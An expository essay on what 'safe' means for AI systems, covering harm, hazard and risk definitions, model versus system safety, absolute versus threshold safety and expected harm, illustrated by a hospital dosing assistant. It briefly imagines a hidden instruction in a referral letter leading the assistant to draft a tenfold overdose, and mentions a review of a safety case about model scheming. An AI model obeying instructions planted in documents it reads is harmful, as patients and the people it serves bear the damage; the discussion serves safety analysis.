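# Defining AI safety: degrees of safety, malfunction, and the line between safety and security

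## What a safety claim is about

AI safety is a field of research that studies how AI causes harm and how to prevent it, but "safe" is also a judgment that developers, buyers and regulators make about particular AI systems. That judgment is harder to define. Several dozen researchers tried at a US National Science Foundation workshop in Philadelphia in February 2025, and their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), concedes that no single concise definition exists. Some took "safe" to mean that a system never enters certain states, such as a drone hitting the ceiling. Others took it to mean that a system withstands attack, or that the people around it can understand its behaviour. They agreed that safety depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the home of someone who needs care.

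Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft one million medicine doses a year. Pharmacists check the drafts and catch 90% of the dangerous ones. A few patients a year still receive a dose that injures them, though fewer than when doctors wrote every dose by hand. Whether the assistant is safe depends on whether "safe" means no risk, low enough risk, or less risk than before.

Now suppose the hospital has told the assistant to round doses up to whole vials to cut waste, knowing that some frail patients will get too much. The assistant complies, and a patient falls ill. Nothing malfunctioned, so it is unclear whether this was a safety failure. Suppose instead that an outsider hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the assistant reads it and drafts ten times the right dose. The patient suffers the same overdose that an ordinary error would have caused, but the hospital's safety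 and security teams may each think the case belongs to the other.

People can argue for a long time about whether an assistant is safe without noticing that they mean different things by "the assistant" or have different harms in mind when they say "safe".

### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers in most industries take their definitions from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who draft technical standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

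The definition "potential source of harm" is broad enough to cover the medicine itself. In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson (2026), an engineer at MIT, defines hazards more narrowly as states of the system that can lead to a loss. One of her hospital examples is giving a patient the wrong medication. This narrower definition is more useful because it picks out something the staff can watch for and prevent. In the dosing example, a dangerous draft waiting in a patient's record is a hazard even though it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

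Getting from hazard to risk takes some arithmetic. ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Suppose one draft in a thousand is dangerous. That gives 1,000 dangerous drafts a year. Pharmacists miss a tenth of them, so 100 go to the wards. Suppose that nurses notice most of these, or the patients tolerate them, and one in ten does injury:

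1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10 injuries a year.

The risk also depends on what those ten injuries are. Ten rashes and ten deaths have the same probability and very different severity.

The guide considers a risk tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on the current values of society, and it uses "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats the guide's definition of safety for electrical energy storage systems and adds that intolerable risk should be defined case by case. Leveson prefers to define safety without probabilities, as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, and focuses on controlling hazards rather than estimating how often they will cause harm.

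Security means protecting a system, its data or its rules of use against deliberate attack. An attacker is anyone who tries to get past that protection. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*). For the doctored referral letter, the threat model might describe someone who wants to hurt one patient, can send post to the hospital but cannot log in to its computers, and knows that the assistant reads incoming letters. A common rule of thumb treats accidents as safety problems and attacks as security problems, but it works less well in more complicated cases.

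### Habli's definition for AI

Ibrahim Habli, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, adapted the engineering definition of safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), which defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first edition of ISO/IEC's guide already had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Habli added "caused by the use of AI", and the important word in that addition is "use".

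Habli uses "use" to mean the algorithm in its technological, physical and social setting. For the dosing assistant, that setting includes the patient records it draws on, the pumps that deliver the drug, and how well a tired pharmacist can spot a bad draft. It also includes the hospital's reasons for buying the assistant. Habli lists reliance on technology to make up for staff shortages as part of the context, so if the hospital bought the assistant to employ fewer pharmacists, that bears on whether the use is safe. The supplier can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a human signed off the dose, because Habli also counts indirect causation, giving the example of clinical software that only advises while a clinician makes the final decision.

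Habli starts with the traditional engineering view of harm, which has grown from bodily injury to include damage to property, psychological well-being and the environment. He accepts that discussions of AI safety now also cover discrimination, misinformation, privacy and threats to democratic institutions, and he argues that safety work should address these systematically too. But he wants to keep the methods that engineers developed for physical and psychological harm.

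Habli asks to whom a risk is "unacceptable", and given what else. A level of risk that satisfies the head of pharmacy may look different to the parent of a child on the ward. The second question brings in the benefits, such as patients getting their medicine sooner. Habli regards this as a social decision that no calculation can settle, and in which the people affected, or someone they trust to represent them, should take part.

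The definition works best when an AI system has one job. Habli notes that developers of general-purpose models often avoid naming a purpose or context, and that the organisations deploying them, such as hospitals, usually lack the access to the model and its data that they would need to estimate risk properly.

### Model, system or use

A safety claim can be about a model, a deployed system, or one use of that system. The model is the trained network on its own. The deployed system also includes the model's instructions, its connections to other software, its filters and the staff around it. A claim about one use might cover drafting doses for adults but not for newborns.

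Much of what is called safety testing examines the model on its own. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes the usual practice as testing isolated prompts and responses without considering the deployment, interface or user, and reports that benchmark scores often fail to predict how a model behaves once deployed. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) writes that developers' safety frameworks have the same focus. They test what the model can do and how tightly the developer contains it, against the developer's own standards. Singhal considers this closer to security than to safety, but grants that containment can reduce real risk.

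System safety engineers have long objected to all this. The blog post *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Leveson's statement, in her book *Engineering a Safer World*, that safety "is a system property, not a component property". Accidents tend to come from interactions among parts, each of which may be working as intended. In her recent paper, Leveson gives the example of a gun. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from yourself, is both reliable and safe. Firing it in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, though the gun is just as reliable. Likewise, the dosing assistant can become less safe without any change to the model. If the hospital cuts its pharmacists and the share of dangerous drafts they catch falls from 90% to 50%, then 500 bad doses reach the wards instead of 100, and on the earlier assumptions 50 patients are injured instead of ten.

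*AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), is the best-known version of the argument as applied to AI. Its central example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to lure people to a malicious web page. A phishing email may mention an approaching deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model could therefore refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. Training a model to be more cautious doesn't help much in these cases, because the model lacks information about how its output will be used. Some misuse will get through, and the model will turn down some innocent requests.

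The claim is mainly about misuse, and the two authors think it holds less strongly for accidents, bias and other failures. They also allow exceptions for outputs that are wrong whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual imagery of children. They first listed non-consensual intimate images of adults as an exception too, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. That case still differs from email, because a developer can refuse all nudes and lose little, whereas refusing all emails would leave it without a product.

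The argument assumes that the model lacks context, so it is weaker for AI agents. An agent that researches the target, writes the email, builds the fake page and breaks into the account has most of the context. Narayanan and Kapoor mention such a sequence as something testers should watch for. A model that does the whole job may well have enough context to refuse, although an attacker can still divide the work into pieces that look harmless.

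A more direct reply came within two months. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Some dangers come with the model wherever it is used. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, compare a system deliberately built and tuned for harmful capabilities to a weapon, likely to do harm in any context, and a general-purpose system to a hammer. They say that safety is at least as much a matter of the system as of the model, but they also call the underlying safety of the base model crucial. Singhal criticises model-centred frameworks but gives another reason to pay attention to the model, because a systematic flaw in it affects every deployment at once. Reliability engineers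 call this a common-mode failure. If the dosing model sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams and 200 hospitals use it, all 200 have the problem at the same time, and only the developer can fix it for all of them.

This reply is correct, but it answers a slightly different question. Cullen is discussing where to fix a problem, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly discussing where safety can be judged, and they acknowledge that work on models is not useless. The developer should certainly fix the confusion of units, but how many patients it injures in the meantime still depends on each hospital's pharmacists. It therefore makes sense to use "safe" only for a system in a stated use, and to report specific facts about a model instead, such as its error rate on dosing questions or how often it refuses a certain kind of request. The exceptions are outputs that are harmful in themselves,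 for which the model can be judged without further context.

A safety claim also needs to specify the system's version and the period the claim covers. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, but an AI product often relies on a model that another company maintains. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the supplier may update this model outside the owner's control, so that the assessed configuration no longer exists. The period can also include the time before release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises many safety cases for advanced AI because they argue only that a finished system is safe to deploy, with little about the decisions made during development. ISO/IEC, by contrast,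 cover the whole life of a product from design to disposal.

### Which harms count

A hospital that has settled what it means by "the assistant" may still use "safe" to mean only that the assistant won't cause overdoses, while its critics mean something much wider. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the wider meaning came about. It borrows the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts to do with harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated and intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating somebody online, and milder acts, such as those that were unintended or happened only once.

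Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" has expanded beyond its engineering definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. The word now also covers new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice (a hiring tool that disadvantages one group, propaganda that wears down trust in elections) and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI ends human civilisation or permanently cripples it. It has also expanded to less severe harm. Safety engineers used to count trauma and other severe psychological injury, and some researchers now want safety tests for chatbots to cover users' emotional well-being. Fearnley and Habli see the technology itself as a main cause, since a chatbot can affect a person's mood in ways that a pressure valve cannot.

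They decline to say whether the expansion is progress. They say its benefits include risk assessments that cover more of what can go wrong, and pressure on developers to specify which harms they mean. Its costs include disputes within the field and the possibility that the word "safety" may become too broad to use. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

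As history, the account is more accurate about justice and well-being than about existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that the idea that AI safety is about catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If they are right, existential risk was part of the field from the start, and it looks like an addition only when AI safety is compared with aviation or nuclear engineering. Extinction would also involve a very large number of deaths, and safety engineers have always counted death as a harm. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and self-direction, which safety engineers did not traditionally count.

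Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, favor a broad definition of AI safety. They distinguish three conceptions of the field. The Safety Conception includes a research project if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any kind from the development and deployment of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that applies the techniques of safety engineering.

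They judge the three by how well each explains what unifies existing research and by how much each would help to reduce harm. On the first test, they argue that a focus on catastrophe draws an arbitrary line. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training data, and research on interpreting or attacking models is much the same whichever of the two worries you. The engineering view would exclude proposals to license large models and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, because neither looks like engineering. On the second test, they say that a community that chooses projects purely by how much harm they prevent will prevent more harm than one that rules some projects out in advance. They answer the worry that catastrophic risk would then get less attention by saying that it would get exactly as much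 as it merits.

That last argument is close to true by definition. It also assumes that people can rank very different projects by expected harm prevented, and nobody has a reliable way to compare a study of biased hiring with one on AI takeover. A community that can't rank them may do better with a narrower focus. The argument from explanation is stronger, and it doesn't make everything a safety matter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about legitimate power and about what is owed to people an AI system has already harmed, because work on these questions is not an attempt to prevent harm.

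*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) takes a position in between, adding psychological harm to physical harm but going no further. A safety assessment has to identify a risk, analyse its causes and judge whether it is acceptable. The paper argues that current methods cannot do this for systemic harms, which unfold slowly and through politics and culture, and would leave those harms to "ethical AI". One of its cases is close to the dosing assistant. A study of Dora, an automated telephone assistant that holds clinical consultations in the British health service, warned that clinicians might burn out sooner if Dora handled all the easy patients. Pharmacists who spend their days checking machine-written drafts for errors could face something similar, and exhausted pharmacists catch fewer errors.

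The boundary is unclear in other places as well. If the assistant misjudges doses for an ethnic group that is scarce in its training data, the resulting overdose is also a form of discrimination. Still, much of the disagreement eases once we distinguish defining a field from making a safety claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field, which can include work on every harm. A hospital making a claim about one product has to limit it to the harms it has assessed and name them.

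### Repairing a vague claim

The claim "Our hospital uses a safe AI model" doesn't specify the system, its use or the harm it is safe from. Experienced developers leave similar gaps. In a safety case, Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue unwanted aims covertly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by the outside reviewers, says it was unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The company had limited the claim to "internal deployment", but did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what, and under whose oversight. Without these details, a reviewer can check all the evidence and still not know exactly what claim it supports.

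A better version of the hospital's sentence would be longer:

> From January to December, version 4 of the dosing assistant will draft doses for adult inpatients, and a pharmacist will check every draft before the pharmacy releases the medicine. The hospital expects wrong doses to injure no more than ten patients per million drafts. Its medicines board, which includes patients, has accepted that level. The claim does not cover children, strain on staff or deliberate tampering. It lapses if the supplier changes the model or if pharmacists catch fewer than 90% of dangerous drafts.

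The longer claim leaves out the word "safe", which ISO/IEC recommend replacing with the objective wherever possible, so that a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. They warn that people tend to hear "safe" as a promise of no risk at all. People can also contest the longer claim. A pharmacist can dispute the 90%, and a patient can ask why the board settled on ten injuries, or why nobody has assessed the children's ward.

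## Deciding whether "safe" means no risk, little enough risk or less risk

A patient who reads the hospital's longer claim may still ask whether the assistant is safe, and the answer depends on what the patient means by "safe".

Absolute safety means the absence of harm or of risk. Threshold safety means risk at or below a level that somebody has accepted. Comparative safety means less risk than an alternative, as in "version 5 is safer than version 4".

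### A yes-or-no verdict on a graded scale

People arguing over whether safety is "binary" or "graded" often confuse these notions. Suppose that doctors working by hand injure 25 patients per million doses, version 4 of the assistant injures ten, and version 5 injures six. None of them is absolutely safe. Version 5 is safer than version 4, which is safer than the doctors. Under the board's limit of ten, both versions pass and the doctors fail. If the board lowers the limit to five, both versions fail, although neither has become more dangerous and their ranking hasn't changed.

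In symbols, let r(x) be the risk of system x, treated for simplicity as a single number, and let t be the limit:

- x is absolutely safe if r(x) = 0.
- x is safe by the threshold if r(x) ≤ t.
- x is safer than y if r(x) < r(y).

The threshold gives a yes-or-no verdict by setting a limit on a graded scale of risk, and absolute safety is the case where that limit is zero. Someone who says safety is yes-or-no and someone who says it comes in degrees may therefore both be describing the same board decision.

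A system that meets a safety limit is safer than one that fails it, but the safer of two systems may still fail the limit. A parachute that opens 60% of the time is safer than one that opens half the time, but both are too dangerous to use. Similarly, a developer that calls a new model its safest so far hasn't said whether the model is safe enough.

A slide from Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, treats safety as both a threshold and a scale. It quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's threshold definition, a state in which aviation risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". It also gives a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, which puts safety on a scale as the opposite of risk, so that high safety means low risk. A grid on the slide multiplies a probability score from 1 to 3 by a severity score from 1 to 3. An airline could combine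 the two definitions by accepting every hazard that scores three or less on this grid.

Philosophers have found "safety" harder to define. Two titles in the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *List of Publications in English* (2016) illustrate the difficulty: "Safety is More Than the Antonym of Risk" (2006, with Niklas Möller and Martin Peterson) and "Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept" (2012). The 2006 paper distinguishes an absolute concept of safety, which requires that a thing pose no risk, from a relative one, which requires only that the risk be reduced to a tolerable level.

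Three statements about safety each sound right but cannot all be true: a safe thing cannot hurt you; almost anything can hurt you, including stairs, aspirin and buses; and stairs, aspirin and buses are safe. If "safe" has an absolute sense and a relative sense, speakers can remove the contradiction by saying which they mean. If "safe" is a single concept with both an absolute and a relative requirement, explaining what they mean is less reliable, because listeners may still hear a promise of no risk after the speaker has said that they are not making one. ISO/IEC's advice to avoid the word altogether makes more sense in the second case.

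### Safety as freedom from loss

Some experienced engineers defend an absolute notion of safety, even though almost nothing is absolutely safe. Ladkin, a computer scientist who examined the standard definitions, quotes the one from Leveson's 1995 textbook: "Safety is freedom from accidents or losses." An accident is an unplanned and undesired event that results in at least a specified level of loss. Ladkin points out that people have to stipulate what counts as a loss and how large it must be. Even this definition therefore has a cut-off, but it applies to the severity of the harm, not its probability. The hospital could decide that a passing headache is too minor to be a loss, but it could not exclude ten overdoses a year on the grounds that there are only ten.

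Leveson has two main objections to building an acceptable probability into the definition of safety. The first is Habli's question of whose judgment counts. British standards often require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and the person paying for the precautions may judge that differently from the person who could die without them. The second is that science cannot settle how safe is safe enough, a view Habli shares. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific", and an engineer who answers one inside the definition of safety presents a value judgment as a technical one. Leveson would rather have everyone start from the same ideal and measure how close a system comes to it.

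Her analogy is a bank account. Few people would call their account secure if it had only two break-ins a month, or an "acceptable" number.

The analogy is persuasive largely because two break-ins a month is far more than anyone would accept. Customers keep their savings in banks even though they know that banks sometimes lose money to thieves. Leveson's definition also still requires value judgments, since stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. But it makes these judgments visible, so a board that writes "a rash is not a loss" has to defend that decision to patients with rashes.

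Leveson goes further and calls "safer" undefined. If one nuclear bomb went off by accident, she writes, nobody would call that safer than two going off. This is hard to reconcile with measuring how close a system comes to the ideal, because any such measure will put some systems closer than others, and we ordinarily call those systems safer. Her example shows that a comparison can be useless when both outcomes are intolerable, but it is very useful to a hospital choosing between six injuries and ten.

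More recently, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) defended the absolute notion for AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells one class of cases from another. The paper argues that a system that causes harm is unsafe however high it scores. Kroll and colleagues take a safety claim to mean that the system will avoid the defined losses in all foreseen states of the system and its environment. They contrast this with risk management, which tries to keep the probability of losses below a tolerable level.

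Like "all swans are white", a claim about all states can be refuted by one counterexample but never proved by examples, which is why Kroll and colleagues say that safety can only be falsified. This makes an absolute claim much easier to refute than a threshold claim. If the hospital says that no foreseen state leads to a tenfold overdose, one such overdose in a foreseen state refutes the claim. If it says that the assistant injures ten patients a year on average, an eleventh injury in one year is only weak evidence against the claim, because eleven or more will occur in about four years out of ten when the true average is exactly ten and the injuries are independent.

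The word "foreseen" weakens this advantage. If nobody thought of hidden instructions in referral letters, the claim about foreseen states can still be true after such instructions cause an overdose. Kroll and colleagues themselves warn that a real system can behave in ways that analysts' assumptions don't cover. An accident from an unforeseen state should therefore count against the analysis, even if it doesn't strictly refute the claim.

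They also worry that thresholds "launder acceptability", meaning that an organisation under financial pressure tolerates more risk while still appearing to be in control. In their account, an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model, and any organisation can get under a limit by changing the estimate in this way. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

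### What an absolute goal changes

If safety means no risk, then no useful medicine, vehicle or dosing assistant is safe, and a hospital cannot use the word to choose between products. Defenders of absolute safety concede most of this objection. Leveson says that engineers have no use for the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and should talk about hazards and losses. Kroll and colleagues write that people can improve safety but never "solve" it. These defenders treat absolute safety as a goal because engineers do different work when they aim for no risk than when they accept some.

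Leveson says engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard from the design, then make it rarer, then stop it from leading to an accident, and only as a last resort limit the damage. An engineer with a limit of ten injuries may start anywhere on this list and stop as soon as the estimate drops below ten. Training pharmacists to spot more bad drafts might be enough. An engineer aiming for no injuries would first ask whether the assistant needs to type numbers at all. For drugs where a tenfold error kills, the assistant could choose from a short list of standard doses, none of which is ten times another. That would eliminate tenfold errors, which is worth doing even if the hospital already meets its limit.

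Sweden applied this idea on a larger scale. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. Engineers built roundabouts, where cars collide more slowly and at less dangerous angles, and ran barriers down the middle of three-lane roads. The barriers cut deaths on those roads by around 80%. Annual road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. Better cars will have contributed to that fall too, but the barriers are the kind of measure needed to meet the goal. Vision Zero still allows for crashes that cause only minor damage or injuries. Kroll and colleagues similarly say that the aim for cars cannot be to prevent every crash, only to make crashes survivable.

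Eliminating hazards will prevent accidents only if the definition of a hazard covers every route to an accident. Under Leveson's 1995 definition, a hazard is a system state that will "lead inevitably" to an accident given other conditions in the environment. Ladkin tested this definition on a toy world, which we can picture as three counters, with x and y as the system and z as its environment. Each counter can move from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, only one moves at a time, and a loss occurs if x, y and z ever read 1, 2, 3. Suppose they now read 1, 1, 3. The next counter to move is equally likely to be x or y. If y moves, the loss occurs at once, but if x moves, it can never occur. Because the loss is not inevitable, the system is not in a hazard state under Leveson's definition, even though it has a 50% chance of a loss on the next move.

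Leveson's more recent wording, "states that can lead to" a loss, covers this case. But it also covers almost any state in which the assistant drafts a dose, so the hospital still has to decide which hazards deserve its attention.

An absolute goal has other drawbacks. Money spent on preventing the last dosing injury might instead prevent twenty falls on the wards. A target of zero also gives staff a reason to hide failures. A ward manager who must report zero overdoses may record the next one as something else. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with a culture of "no bad news", where people keep quiet about problems, especially those with no ready solution.

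The hospital can't use the goal of no risk to decide whether to switch the assistant on next Monday, because every option carries some risk, including leaving the job to doctors. The board needs to compare the options' risks and apply a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The goal of no risk is more useful to the designers, who should keep removing hazards after the assistant meets that limit.

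### An acceptable risk can still be unsafe

ISO/IEC and Habli both define safety in terms of which risks people accept. This creates a different problem, because whether people accept a risk depends on what they get in return.

Suppose a cancer drug kills one patient in a hundred, and doctors prescribe it because most of these patients would otherwise die. Then another company releases a drug that works as well and kills nobody. The old drug's risk is no longer acceptable, though its effect on the body hasn't changed. If "safe" means "of acceptable risk", the release of the new drug made the old one unsafe. It seems more accurate to say that the old drug was never safe but used to be worth the risk.

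The hospital could make the same mistake. If half its doctors fell ill, the board might accept 30 injuries per million from the assistant because patients would otherwise go without medicine. That could be the right decision, but calling the assistant "safe" because of it would hide that the board had tripled the injury rate it would accept.

Defenders of the usual definition can point out that people adjust the word "safe" to what is achievable. Surgeons call a heart operation safe without meaning that it is as safe as a haircut. But they are comparing it with other operations of its kind, and that comparison doesn't depend on how badly the patient needs it. A safety threshold can work the same way. The board could set its limit by harm alone and decide separately whether to go ahead. In an emergency, it would then say that it had knowingly accepted an assistant that failed the board's safety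 limit, which would be awkward to announce but would let patients know what had happened.

### When the estimate may be wrong

The board's limit applies to estimated risk. Suppose two suppliers each estimate that their assistant will injure ten patients per million, but one has records from five million doses and the other ran a two-week trial. If safety depended only on estimated risk, the two assistants would be equally safe, but most pharmacists would prefer the one with records from five million doses.

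Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that the traditional definition, "the lower the risk, the higher the safety", is inadequate because it leaves out gaps in knowledge. Every evaluation of risk is an estimate where people and technology interact, so Möller concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is not achievable. He instead proposes an intersubjective concept that accounts for how well people know the risk.

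Engineers already act as if he were right. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. A cost-benefit analyst would leave them out, but Hansson thinks a good naval engineer should include them because the calculation may be wrong. Bridge builders follow similar reasoning when they use a safety factor of two, designing a bridge to carry twice the largest load they expect. The factor covers heavy loads and weak steel, which engineers can partly describe with probabilities. It also covers human error and unforeseen kinds of failure, for which they have no good probability estimates.

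A hospital that followed Hansson would keep its pharmacists checking drafts even if a new version of the assistant appeared to meet the limit without their checks.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. There is always another barrier to add, and a billion dollars could save many lives from dangers that nobody doubts. An analyst could also answer that the chance of a mistake belongs in the calculation. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is badly wrong, and in that case the ship has one chance in a hundred of sinking, then the overall chance of sinking is at least

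1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,

however small a figure the original analysis gave. The lifeboats may then be worth buying on ordinary grounds. Hansson doubts that anyone can find the right numbers for such a correction, since it is hard for a calculation to allow for its own errors. Even a rough figure would improve on the implicit assumption that the chance of a mistake is zero.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven replied to the 2006 paper that safety can be the opposite of risk if risk is defined to include uncertainty about the estimate. His later paper, *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (2021), applies risk research to a dispute between Leveson and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who wants to define safety by how many things go right. Aven argues that the literature on these approaches contains little discussion of risk and would benefit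 from more.

Much of the disagreement between Aven and the philosophers is about how to define "risk". Whichever definition the hospital prefers, it should say how strong its evidence is when it publishes its estimate of ten. It should also expect some comparisons to have no clear answer. If one assistant has an estimate of eight from a short trial and another an estimate of ten from years of records, the evidence may not show which is safer.

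### How people use the word

Patients will read the hospital's claim in ordinary English, so ordinary usage matters. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, studied how people use these words in everyday language by coding their grammatical and lexical contexts. People often use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in the comparative, as in "safer" and "more secure", and the researchers take this as evidence against reading the words as all-or-nothing concepts.

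The ordinary word "safer" is good evidence that safety comes in degrees, but weaker evidence against an absolute end to the scale. "Fuller" and "straighter" are ordinary words too, yet a completely full glass can't get any fuller. The linguists Rotstein and Winter, and Kennedy and McNally, analyse "safe" as an adjective with an end point of this sort. Something is completely safe when no danger is left, but danger has no upper limit. The modifiers English speakers use fit this analysis. "Completely safe" and "slightly dangerous" sound natural, while "completely dangerous" and "slightly safe" sound odd.

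Words of this kind can also be used loosely. Few people would accuse a theatre manager of lying if she called the house full with three seats empty. This view connects the three notions of safety. "Safer" means closer to the no-risk end of the scale, absolute safety is that end, and a threshold sets how close is close enough to count as safe. It also explains why the hospital's "safe" can mislead. The patient takes it to mean no risk, while the board means little enough risk, and the two may have very different ideas of how much risk is reasonable.

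Boholm and colleagues also report that "safe" and "secure" have so many senses that a single definition would be extremely difficult to write, so the hospital should be careful with such words. Specialists mostly define "risk" as a quantity, they find, but everyday speakers rarely use the word for a number. A leaflet that gives the risk as "ten patients in every million doses" will probably serve patients better than one that calls it low.

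How people use the word "safe" can settle how readers are likely to understand a claim. But a bridge could fall down even if everyone in England called it safe, and usage can't settle how many injuries a hospital should accept or whether engineers should aim for zero.

### Safety properties in software

Computer scientists have a yes-or-no notion of safety. In formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. More exactly, if a run of the program violates the property, the violation shows up after a finite number of steps and nothing the program does later can undo it. "The program never approves a dose above the listed maximum" is a safety property. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is instead what computer scientists call a liveness property, because the answer might still come however long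 a user has waited.

A program either has a given safety property or lacks it. Suppose the hospital adds a small filter that compares each draft with a table of maximum doses and blocks any draft above the maximum. A proof that the filter works could cover every possible draft, including ones no tester would think of, which testing a million drafts could not do. Kroll and colleagues similarly treat a safety claim as a statement about all foreseen states.

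The proof covers only part of what patients care about. It assumes the table is correct, so if a clerk has entered 50 milligrams instead of 5, the filter will let through a tenfold overdose exactly as specified. The proof doesn't rule out doses that are under the maximum but still too high for a frail patient. It also doesn't cover the pump that delivers the drug or the nurse who picks up the wrong chart.

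Kroll and colleagues accept that formal verification can support a safety argument, because it can show that a program meets its specification. But they stress that every such proof rests on strong assumptions, and that a component can meet its specification and still interact badly with others. Some of the assumptions concern the hardware. On the space shuttle mission STS-124, a crack in a sensor circuit made a diode act as a capacitor, and the shuttle's control modules then read the same sensors differently. A valid proof about the software would not have helped if it assumed that all the modules would receive the same reading.

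An assistant that is switched off also satisfies the property trivially, because it never approves a dose above the maximum. But a patient who needs insulin can still die without it.

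## Measuring how safe a system is

Even with a filter that blocks doses above a listed maximum, the hospital's board still needs to know how many patients the assistant will injure, and how badly.

Version 5 of the assistant injures six patients per million doses. Suppose that five of them recover and one dies. A rival product injures three patients per million doses, but one recovers and two die. The rival is twice as safe when judged by the number of injuries, but it kills twice as many people.

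### Expected harm

To compare the two products, the board needs a number for severity as well as probability. Suppose it counts a recoverable injury as 1 and a death as 50. It can then calculate the expected harm by multiplying the probability of each kind of harm, p, by its severity, s, and adding the results:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Over a million doses, version 5 scores 5 × 1 + 1 × 50 = 55 and the rival scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 50 = 101. The rival does better only if a death counts for less than four recoverable injuries, which few patients would accept. The weight of 50 is a value judgment, so the board should publish it with the score so that anyone who disagrees can recalculate the score with a different weight.

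The board also has to decide what to include in the sum. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. A hospital using that definition could offset injuries to patients with money saved. For safety work, they give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which considers only harm.

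Many organisations use rough scores instead of probabilities. On the Swedish transport agency's grid, a common nuisance scores 3 × 1 = 3 and a rare catastrophe scores 1 × 3 = 3, so an airline with a limit of three would accept both. But the scores are only ranks, and a plane crash is far more than three times as bad as a spilled coffee.

### Equal expected harm, different dangers

Even with good numbers, expected harm leaves out things that people care about. Suppose one AI system controls a crane and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person. Another controls a dam above a town and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. Their expected harm is the same:

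1/100 × 1 = 1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.

Someone responsible for thousands of cranes and dams might reasonably treat the two as equal, because choosing the lowest expected harm each time will minimise deaths in the long run. But there are reasons to rank either one as worse. If ten people work under the crane, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, whereas each of the 10,000 people in the town has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. A worker could fairly complain of bearing a thousand times a resident's risk. On the other hand, a dam failure would also destroy the town's hospital and schools, and kill most of the people who would have looked after the survivors. The board could allow for this by rating 10,000 deaths as more than 10,000 times as severe as one death, but it would have to choose how much more.

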